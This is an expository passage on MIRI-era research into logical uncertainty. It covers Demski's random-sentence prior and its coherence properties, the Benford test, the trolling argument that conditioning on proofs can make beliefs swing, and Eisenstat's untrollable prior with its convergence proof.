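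2. The approximation almost certainly draws W at late stages. If W takes 40 bits, the chance of missing it is about 37 per cent at stage 40 and less than one in a trillion at stage 45.
3. The approximation can reject W only because of a contradiction it has overlooked among the programs it drew earlier. In nearly every run only a limited number of programs come before W, so a long enough search exposes their contradictions.
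4. Statement number t in W's list is therefore almost certainly on the final list at stage t, although the search may be nowhere near a proof of it.
5. Programs that print only φₜ, or only not-φₜ, need a fixed number of bits plus about 2 log₂ t to specify t. With 2ᵗ draws, the approximation almost certainly finds both, and the extra rule ensures that it keeps exactly one. The same holds for ψₜ and χₜ.
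6. The search notices simple contradictions, so the final list contains exactly one of φₜ, ψₜ and χₜ. Their probabilities therefore add up to nearly 1.

For the second condition, suppose each sentence implies the next. In any completion the sentences are false up to some point and true afterwards, or they are all false. For each possible switching point k, a program prints the negations of the sentences before k and then all the later sentences as they stand. In runs that lead to a completion with that switching point, the approximation accepts this program at late stages and so accepts φₜ. In runs where every sentence is false, it accepts not-φₜ. Pₜ(φₜ) therefore converges to the probability that there is a switching point. (The 2015 post swaps the two cases in one sentence, but its final value is right.)

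This proof doesn't carry over to Demski's original prior. The nearest equivalent to W is a sentence saying that everything W prints is true, and an earlier draw may have excluded it. However, nobody has shown that approximations to the original prior lack uniform coherence.

### Inductive coherence

*Inductive Coherence* grew out of this work and, according to MIRI, was first titled "Uniform coherence". Its definition has the same three conditions but is slightly stricter about timing. It covers every sequence whose n-th sentence a program can print in polynomially many steps, such as n⁵. The approximation must handle the n-th sentence at stage n, whereas under the 2015 definition it need not do so until the program has printed the sentence, at about stage n⁵.

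Garrabrant and colleagues derive several consequences for such sequences:

- If φₙ and ψₙ are provably equivalent for every n, the difference between their values at stage n tends to 0. To see this, apply the third condition to φₙ, not-φₙ and "0 = 1", then to ψₙ, not-φₙ and "0 = 1", and subtract.
- If every φₙ is a theorem, its value at stage n tends to 1, even if the shortest proofs grow faster than exponentially.
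- If no two of the φₙ can both be true, the value of φₙ at stage n tends to 0.

The last of these depends on the second condition. Let ψₙ be "at least one of φ₁, …, φₙ is true". Each ψₙ implies the next, so their values converge to some number p, and the values of not-ψₙ converge to 1 − p. Exactly one of ψₙ₋₁, φₙ and not-ψₙ is true, so the value of φₙ converges to 1 − p − (1 − p) = 0.

The paper proves that the modified prior's approximation is inductively coherent. This improves on coherence in the limit, but the guarantee does not bound the number of stages needed.

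### Predicting a biased coin

A later forum post argues that the modified prior, though built from random programs, does not learn frequencies from data as the universal prior M does. The post's author developed the argument in discussions with Garrabrant and calls it a proof sketch with a gap at the end.

Let S(n) record whether toss n of a coin came up true, where the coin does so 30 per cent of the time. Someone has seen 1,000 tosses and wants to predict the next. Two groups of programs have not yet made a mistake:

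- Some programs predict every toss from the beginning. Even one that imitates the coin perfectly has only about a 2⁻⁸⁸¹ chance of producing the observed results.
- Other programs print nothing about the first 1,000 tosses. It takes only about 20 bits to specify that a program should start at toss 1,001, so these programs have a combined weight of roughly 2⁻²⁰, and no observation so far could have refuted them.

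The programs that start late far outweigh the others, but their predictions don't reflect the data. M avoids this problem because, unlike the modified prior, it requires programs to print their bits from left to right, so a program must print the first 1,000 bits before it can predict bit 1,001.

The gap concerns programs that predict some of the observed tosses and skip others. The author couldn't rule out that these repair the prior, but thought it very unlikely, because a group of programs can learn only by making predictions that could be wrong. For example, after 40 predictions, a program that predicts only tosses 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has lost a factor of about 2³⁵ in weight. A program that predicts nothing until the next toss in that sequence needs only about 11 bits to specify where to start. This example doesn't cover every possible mixture of programs, so the gap remains. The author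 expected a similar argument to work against Demski's original prior but didn't examine it.

The sketch has a further difficulty, which depends on how the observations enter. If they are on the list from the start, the comparison of weights is right. Under ordinary conditioning, however, later programs must supply the 1,000 results that a late starter leaves open, which brings in the same factor of about 2⁻⁸⁸¹. A run that begins with a late starter and continues with the coin imitator is therefore about a million times less probable than one that begins with the imitator.

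The first program drawn is the coin imitator with some fixed probability, so the modified prior gives any sequence of results at least that fraction of its probability under the coin. This is the same guarantee that lets M learn, and under ordinary conditioning the predictions approach 0.3.

The objection is stronger for mathematics, where the observed cases are theorems. The first thousand digits of pi follow from PA, so they are in effect on the list from the start, and a late starter never has to account for them. *Inductive Coherence* reaches a compatible conclusion without using this argument. It says an estimator should give 10 per cent to "the 10^100th digit of pi is a 7", but that there is no reason to expect an inductively coherent approximation to do so.

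### The Benford test

Garrabrant had already proposed a test for this ability. In many collections of numbers, the first digit is d with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d), a pattern called Benford's law. It provably holds for the powers of 3. For example, six of the first twenty powers of 3 begin with a 1, a frequency of 0.3, and the law predicts log₁₀(2), or about 0.301.

The test uses powers of 3 that nobody can calculate. They are written in arrow notation, where each added arrow repeats the previous operation: 3↑3 is 3³ = 27, 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 3s more than seven trillion levels high. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) considers the sentences "the first digit of 3↑…↑3 is a 1", with n arrows in the n-th sentence. A program passes if it answers within a set time limit and its probabilities for these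 sentences converge to log₁₀(2). MIRI announced the report on 30 September (*New paper*, 2015).

The first version, in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, uses the Ackermann numbers, which grow in a similar way. If n is a power of 10, the n-th Ackermann number is also a power of 10 and begins with a 1, so the program must give probability 1 to those cases and 0.301 to the rest.

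A program could pass by having the number 0.301 written into it, so the researchers wanted one that finds the figure by a general method. Their generalised test covers every sequence of provable or refutable sentences that looks like the tosses of a coin with some bias p. "Looks like" has a precise meaning here. Any fast program may pick out a subsequence, and among its first m sentences the fraction that are provable must lie within

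c × K × √(log log m) / √m

of p, where K is the length of the program in bits and c is a constant for the whole sequence. If a fast program could find a subsequence with a clearly different frequency, p would no longer be the best guess there. That the powers in the test behave like this is a conjecture. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, the published version, say that any sufficiently fast-growing sequence obeying Benford's law would serve as well.

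### Known failures and suspected ones

An approximation that assigns probability 1/2 to every sentence until it finds a proof or refutation can converge to a coherent prior, but it fails on the Benford sentences, assigning them 1/2 instead of 0.301.

The evidence is mixed for a predictor modelled on the universal prior. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes an algorithm that draws random programs until one reproduces all the answers known so far, then uses that program's next answer. Garrabrant wrote that it passes a weak version of the test, in which the algorithm can use the fact that only the Benford sentences count, but that it "probably fails" the full one. He had not written up a proof of either claim.

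He did construct a different sequence on which it goes wrong. Let f(n) be a bit that takes 2ⁿ steps to compute and that, to any faster program, looks like a coin with a 1/3 chance of landing on 1. An even-numbered question asks for the value of f at that number. Question 2k + 1 asks whether f(2k + 1) and f(10ᵏ) differ. With k = 3:

- Question 7 asks whether f(7) and f(1000) differ. If the program has time to compute neither, the right probability is 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9.
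- Question 1,000 asks for f(1000). By now the program has time to compute f(7) but not f(1000), so the right probability is still 1/3.

Suppose f(7) is 0. Then questions 7 and 1,000 have the same answer, so a program that answers them differently must have got one wrong. The surviving programs repeat their answer to question 7, and the predictor gives f(1000) a probability of 4/9. If f(7) is 1, they reverse that answer and the probability is 5/9. The method favors programs that get all their answers right together, so it favors those whose later answers are consistent with an early, uninformed guess.

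The late-starter argument and the workshop's 90 per cent example give reasons to suspect that the approximations to Demski's prior and the modified version fail the Benford test, but neither proves it. Garrabrant and his co-authors built an algorithm to pass the test. It looks for a simple class of similar sentences whose truth values appear random, and uses the frequency of true sentences among those it has already settled.

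### Two problems instead of one

The successful algorithm isn't designed to obey the laws of probability in the limit, but it eventually gets each provable or refutable sentence right. Garrabrant and colleagues state this result using successive versions of a sentence, each with another pair of negations, which leaves the meaning unchanged but gives the algorithm more time. They didn't know whether the values converge for an undecidable sentence. They also left open whether any program could both pass the generalised test and converge to a coherent assignment.

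*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty Connection to Random Logical Extensions* points out that learning frequencies concerns only sentences that can be proved or refuted, while the remaining work of coherence concerns only sentences that can't. One could therefore meet both goals by treating the two kinds separately, but no program can determine, for every sentence, which kind it is.

The known algorithms that pass the Benford test stop examining a sequence at the first sentence that appears undecidable. If proofs of true sentences tend to be shorter than refutations of false ones, counting only the settled sentences would overstate how often sentences in the sequence are true, and stopping early avoids that bias. But according to *Benford Test with Gaps*, stopping early also seems to keep these algorithms from being coherent.

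The post also shows that one natural way to handle undecidable sentences is impossible. Suppose a third of the sentences in a random-looking sequence are provable, a third refutable and a third undecidable. The natural goal is for the program's values to converge to 1/2, the frequency of truth among the decidable sentences. The post then replaces the n-th sentence, if it is undecidable, with "the original sentence holds, or the program gives a value below 3/5 at least n times".

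- If the program gives values below 3/5 only finitely often, only finitely many sentences change, so its values should converge to 1/2. But 1/2 is below 3/5.
- If it does so infinitely often, all the undecidable sentences become provable. Two thirds of the sequence is then true and the values should converge to 2/3, which they can't do while falling below 3/5 again and again.

The post therefore requires only that the values approach the range from 1/3 to 2/3, and its author knew of no algorithm that achieves even that.

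MIRI's researchers found a method for inductive coherence within the tradition of assigning probabilities to logical sentences. For frequencies, they used online learning, in which a forecaster makes predictions and finds out later, perhaps after a very long delay, whether they were right. MIRI reported in 2016 that neither method seemed to help with the other problem, and left open whether a single algorithm could solve both.

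## Do beliefs settle when proofs arrive one at a time?

A program that approximates a coherent prior updates its probabilities both by conditioning on outside evidence and by revising its estimates when its search finds a new proof. The revision generally gives different values than conditioning on the new theorem would. *The Two-Update Problem Part 2*, one of a series of forum posts about this mismatch, considers whether conditioning could handle both kinds of update. The plan is to start with a computable prior that encodes very little logic and condition it on each theorem as it is proved.

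*Naturalistic Logical Updates* gives two reasons for wanting a single kind of update. The first, from Christiano's 2014 report, is that a reasoner with two kinds responds differently to a theorem from its own prover than to the same theorem from another computer running the same logic.

The second is a puzzle by Vladimir Slepnev. A trustworthy being commits to a rule and then computes the millionth binary digit of pi. If the digit is 0, it will ask you for $100. If the digit is 1, it will give you $10,000, but only if you would have paid had the digit been 0. The digit turns out to be 0. Someone who gave each value probability 1/2 beforehand would expect a policy of paying to earn $4,950 on average, but someone who already knew the digit would refuse to pay. A reasoner who improves by proving theorems would therefore abandon policies it used to approve of. To judge a policy from the earlier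 standpoint, it needs a prior that leaves the digit uncertain.

### Two sentences and one implication

The crudest such prior treats every sentence as an independent fair coin. For two sentences A and B, the four combinations of true and false each have probability 1/4. A proof that A implies B rules out the combination in which A is true and B is false, leaving three equally likely ones. A is true in one of these and B in two, so the probability of A falls from 1/2 to 1/3 and that of B rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

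The odds of A have gone from 1:1 to 1:2, and those of B from 1:1 to 2:1. Proving an implication has the same effect at any later stage, as long as the other sentence in it is new. A proof of "A implies (A or C)" halves the odds of A, and a proof of "(A and C) implies A" doubles them. There are infinitely many theorems of both kinds, so the odds of A keep changing by factors of two. The probability of A can converge only to 0 or 1, and if A is undecidable, the order of the proofs determines which.

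The post concludes that the coins are too simple, and that a good prior should react less and less to each further implication. It then considers a universal prior over infinite sequences of truth values. This fails because the logically consistent sequences have total probability 0, so conditioning on logic is undefined. Fallenstein suggested giving the programs behind the universal prior a halting oracle. The consistent sequences then have positive probability, but no program can approximate the resulting prior.

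*Naturalistic Logical Updates* proposes a computable prior. It draws random sentences and rejects contradictions, as Demski's process does, but it rejects only those that the decidable logic GLS can detect. GLS combines the rules for "and", "or" and "not" with basic laws about provability, including "if a sentence is provable, it is true". The reasoner conditions on "t is provable" instead of on t. The post leaves open whether the probabilities converge.

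### Showing only true theorems

Demski showed in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* that they need not. He imagines a troll, someone who never lies to the reasoner but chooses which theorems to show. The simplest version of the argument, due mainly to Garrabrant, conditions on the theorems themselves and makes three assumptions about the prior P:

1. A program can compute P.
2. P is propositionally coherent. It obeys the laws of probability and respects every implication that a truth table can establish, but it treats a sentence that starts with "for all" as a sealed unit.
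3. P is weakly non-dogmatic, meaning that no theorem of PA has probability 0.

According to the lemma, for any sentence x with positive probability, some theorem t has P(t | x) ≤ 1/2. If every theorem instead had a probability above 1/2 given x, every refutable sentence would have a probability below 1/2, because its negation is a theorem. A program could then compute these probabilities and sort all sentences into two groups, with every theorem in one and every refutable sentence in the other, which is impossible.

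No program can do this. If one existed, Gödel's method would give a sentence R that PA proves equivalent to "the program puts R in the second group". PA can reproduce the program's run. If R lands in the second group, PA proves R, and R belongs in the first. If R lands in the first, PA refutes R, and it belongs in the second. (A program can calculate P only to within a margin, so strictly the lemma gives a theorem at or below 0.51, or any other figure above 1/2. The rest of the argument works just as well.)

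The troll now shows the reasoner "x implies t", which is a theorem because t is. Let P(x) be 0.5 and P(t | x) be 0.4:

| Combination | Before | After "x implies t" |
|---|---|---|
| x true, t true | 0.2 | 0.286 |
| x true, t false | 0.3 | 0 |
| x false | 0.5 | 0.714 |

Updating on the theorem removes at least half the weight of x and none of the weight of not-x, so the odds of x at least halve. The updated prior satisfies the same three assumptions, so the lemma supplies another theorem and the troll can do the same again. If x starts at even odds, ten rounds bring its probability below one in a thousand.

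To raise the probability of x, the troll lowers the probability of not-x in the same way. It finds a theorem t with P(t | not-x) ≤ 1/2 and shows "not-x implies t". If x is undecidable and the prior gives positive probability to everything that propositional logic allows, the probability of x never reaches 0 or 1. The troll can therefore push it below 0.001, then above 0.999, and repeat this forever.

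Demski gives a real example of the first step. The axiom of choice implies the Banach–Tarski theorem, that a ball can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the same size. Someone who finds this absurd may come to doubt the axiom. That reaction is not foolish, and the troll only has to provoke it repeatedly.

Later proofs can undo a particular drop. If t in the table is independent of x, a proof of t brings the probability of x back to 0.5. But the troll always has more theorems that the reasoner doesn't yet expect. Conditioning on "t is provable" in the GLS prior doesn't help either. Demski proves that there are always some undecidable sentences for which the reasoner has ruled out neither a proof nor a refutation. Whatever order theorems are presented in, a troll can insert extra ones that keep the probabilities of such sentences swinging.

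The same trick also works on many sentences that PA decides, until their proofs or refutations turn up. A reasoner could be almost certain of a sentence the day before its refutation arrives, so the problem remains even if beliefs about undecidable sentences matter little.

### A troll without any skill

A theorem prover has to find proofs in some order, and Demski worried mainly that reasoners might mislead themselves, without any adversary, by searching in a bad order. In May 2016 he published *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It*, which replaces the clever troll with a mechanical one. This troll goes through all the theorems of PA in some order y₁, y₂, … and shows "x implies y₁", "x implies y₂" and so on.

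If x is false, each of these implications holds automatically. Each one therefore multiplies the odds of x by the probability that the reasoner, supposing x and everything shown so far, gives to the next theorem. These factors are close to 1 if the reasoner predicts the troll well, but they must approach 1 fast enough to keep the odds from falling to 0. For example, the product converges to 1/2 if the n-th factor is 1 − 1/n², starting at n = 2, but goes to 0 if the n-th factor is 1 − 1/n.

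For any computable prior of this kind, the product goes to 0. If it stayed positive, the prior would give positive probability to the set of completions of PA. Conditioning on some finite list of answers would then raise the probability of that set above 2/3. Every theorem of PA would then have probability above 2/3 and every refutable sentence below 1/3, so a program could separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which is impossible.

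The argument holds no matter how simple and fast the troll's procedure for listing theorems is, even if the reasoner has far more computing power and excellent methods for predicting sequences. The reasoner is safe only if it proves each theorem before the troll does, in its own order that the troll can't influence, and then the result depends on how good that order is.

Someone at MIRI suggested to Demski that the problem came from ignoring where the theorems came from. If someone shows you coloured balls from a pit, what you learn about the pit depends on how they chose the balls. Similarly, a reasoner who expected the troll to show evidence against x would have no reason to change its belief in x on seeing that evidence. Demski liked the idea but had no good way to model it.

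Demski also began to doubt that learning from proofs had to be conditioning. *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, from June 2016, distinguishes two ways a reasoner might approve of its future beliefs. It might require them to equal its present conditional probabilities given the proof. Or it might require only that it would adopt them now if it knew what they were, so that if it learns its later self will give φ probability 0.8, it gives φ probability 0.8 now. The second requirement implies the first only if the reasoner can predict exactly how its later self will respond to a given proof, which it may be unable to do if the later self has done more computing. Demski had based his case for conditioning on the first requirement and now thought the second might be enough.

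### Conditioning on what came next

Sam Eisenstat found a way to keep conditioning, and Demski published it in January 2018 in *An Untrollable Mathematician*. The prior is Demski's, which draws random sentences weighted by length, except that it rejects a sentence only if a truth table shows that it contradicts earlier ones. Eisenstat changed the evidence by treating the random list as the sequence of sentences that nature, or a theorem prover, reveals. When the first theorem arrives, the reasoner conditions on "the first sentence on the list is t₁". When the second arrives, it conditions on "the second sentence is t₂", and so on.

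In the five-sentence pool, a had probability 37/104 given that "a implies b" was somewhere on the list, and 3/8 given that it came first. Eisenstat's update gives 3/8, because the implication only restricts which sentences can come after it on the list.

The gap widens as more implications arrive. Suppose a troll shows "a implies b₁", "a implies b₂" and so on. Let a and not-a be equally likely to come up, b₁ half as likely as a, b₂ a quarter as likely, and so on, with each negation as likely as its sentence. Counting only these sentences, the probability of a is:

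| Implications shown | Independent coins | Eisenstat's update |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.417 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.380 |
| 3 | 0.111 | 0.363 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.347 |

Under Eisenstat's update, a is kept off the list only if not-a or one of the not-b's is added before it. Because the weights of all sentences add up to 1, the troll soon has to use b's that are rarely drawn. These later b's have little effect, and the probability of a never falls below 0.34.

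Under Demski's prior, the probability of an undecided sentence x is now at least w(x) and at most 1 − w(not-x) after every theorem, whatever theorems the troll picks, because x or not-x might come next. (The post misprints the upper limit as w(not-x). The comments on Demski's later cartoon version, *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, give the correct limit.)

A program can also compute this prior's probabilities to any accuracy, which is impossible for Demski's original. Every truth-table check ends, and the program can enumerate possible draws until the runs that have not yet settled x have a total probability below the allowed error.

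### Why the probabilities converge

Staying between two limits is not the same as settling down. Demski's post contains a proof of convergence, and a reader supplied a tidier choice of sentences for it in the comments. Let x be a sentence that no theorem ever decides, and ε the margin we want:

1. Choose a finite set Φ that contains x and is so large that all sentences outside it have total weight below w(x) × ε/2. From any stage on, x then comes up before any sentence outside Φ with probability above 1 − ε/2. If w(x) is 1/1000 and ε is 0.01, the sentences outside Φ may weigh five millionths in total.
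2. When x comes up, the process accepts or rejects it, which settles the matter. Up to then the run has drawn only from Φ, so its outcome depends only on which combinations of truth values for the sentences in Φ the theorems still allow.
3. There are finitely many such combinations. After some stage N, the theorems have ruled out every combination they will ever rule out.
4. From then on, a new theorem can affect only the runs that leave Φ before x comes up, and the probability of x moves by less than ε.

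The limiting probabilities depend only on which theorems eventually arrive, not on their order. Each theorem has probability 1 once it arrives, so if every theorem of PA arrives, all of them have probability 1 in the limit. The limit also obeys the laws of probability, so it is coherent over PA.

Once every theorem of PA has been added, a truth table rejects exactly those sentences that PA refutes together with the earlier draws. The limit is therefore Demski's prior with the axioms of PA placed first on the list. Eisenstat's update makes the two halves of the two-update problem agree, since conditioning on theorems one by one now leads to the same values as putting the axioms in at the start. But nobody can calculate the stage N, as with any approximation to a coherent assignment over PA. At each stage the reasoner can compute its current probability to any precision, but it doesn't know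 how far that is from the limit.

### Predicting theorems before their proofs

Since the limit is Demski's prior, it has the same trouble with universal statements and with frequencies. What happens before the limit is worse.

Suppose a program prints F(1), F(2), F(3) and so on, all of them theorems, and a prover has confirmed the first million. A person would be nearly sure of the next. Eisenstat's reasoner still gives F(1,000,001) probability 1/2 if F(n) and its negation have equal weight, because the sentence has no truth-table connection to the others. Even a proof of "for all n, F(n)" wouldn't change this, because propositional logic treats the quantified sentence as a single unit. The reasoner also needs the separate theorem that "for all n, F(n)" implies F(1,000,001). The approximations to the modified Demski prior do much better, because when a program prints only theorems, they give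 its outputs high probability long before any proof arrives.

Beliefs under this prior settle for the same reason that they fail to pick up patterns. The next sentence always comes from the same fixed distribution, restricted only by consistency, so a reasoner who has seen a thousand theorems of one kind doesn't expect another. One commenter on the illustrated version called the escape from the troll "a bit cheaty" and compared the reasoner to someone who watches blue block after blue block being picked and never predicts that the next will be blue. The picker need not draw at random, since the convergence proof holds for any order, but the reasoner has to act as if the draws were random.

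Another reader pointed out that trolling is still possible in a weaker form, because only finitely many sentences can have a weight above any given ε. For a sentence 500 bits long, the guaranteed limits are roughly 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ and 1 − 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, so a troll can still move its probability almost anywhere between 0 and 1 before the beliefs settle. The reader found it especially odd that the protection should be good for the first few cases of an induction argument and worthless for the later ones, when all the cases look essentially alike. Demski concluded in the illustrated version that logical induction, the algorithm Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, remained the "gold standard". No troll can keep its beliefs from settling, but it isn't exactly a probability distribution that is updated by conditioning.

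*Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, from February 2018, tries to teach Eisenstat's prior to learn. Its author observed that "reject anything a truth table refutes" is one constraint among many that a program could check quickly. Another is "reject any list that contains both 'program W prints φ' and not-φ", which amounts to trusting W. The proposed process therefore draws random checking programs as well as random sentences:

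1. Each checker reads the list so far and accepts or rejects a proposed next sentence within a time limit.
2. A checker leaves the pool for good if it runs over time, rejects the list as it already stands, or rejects both a sentence and its negation.
3. When the remaining checkers disagree about a sentence, chance decides between the two camps in proportion to their weight, and the losing camp leaves the pool.

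Conditioning on theorems then favours the checkers that have been right so far. The author thought it plausible, but had not yet proved, that the process would learn every true constraint that fits within the time limit. It would also drop the original's unrealistic certainty about every formula that a truth table would settle. A truth table doubles in size with each new atomic sentence, and people are uncertain about large formulas of this kind.

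The author soon found a flaw. Some useful constraints can reach a point where they rule out both φ and not-φ, and the process then discards them. After running long enough, the reasoner becomes nearly certain that such a constraint will eventually fail, even though it has always held. Letting the process halt at that point and rescaling the probabilities might fix this, and the author reported that the result would still be computable.

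No repair can be complete because, as in the argument for the troll, no program can sort the theorems of PA from the sentences PA refutes. Suppose a reasoner came to give probability 0.6 to the hypothesis that its theorems come from a program that will list exactly the theorems of PA, and took everything on that list to be true. It would then give each theorem of PA a probability of at least 0.6, even before seeing a proof, and each refutable sentence at most 0.4. If those probabilities were computable, a program could use them to do the sorting. So a computable reasoner that conditions on proofs can learn to trust many particular patterns, but it can't both recognise that it is being shown the theorems of PA and believe everything that follows from this.
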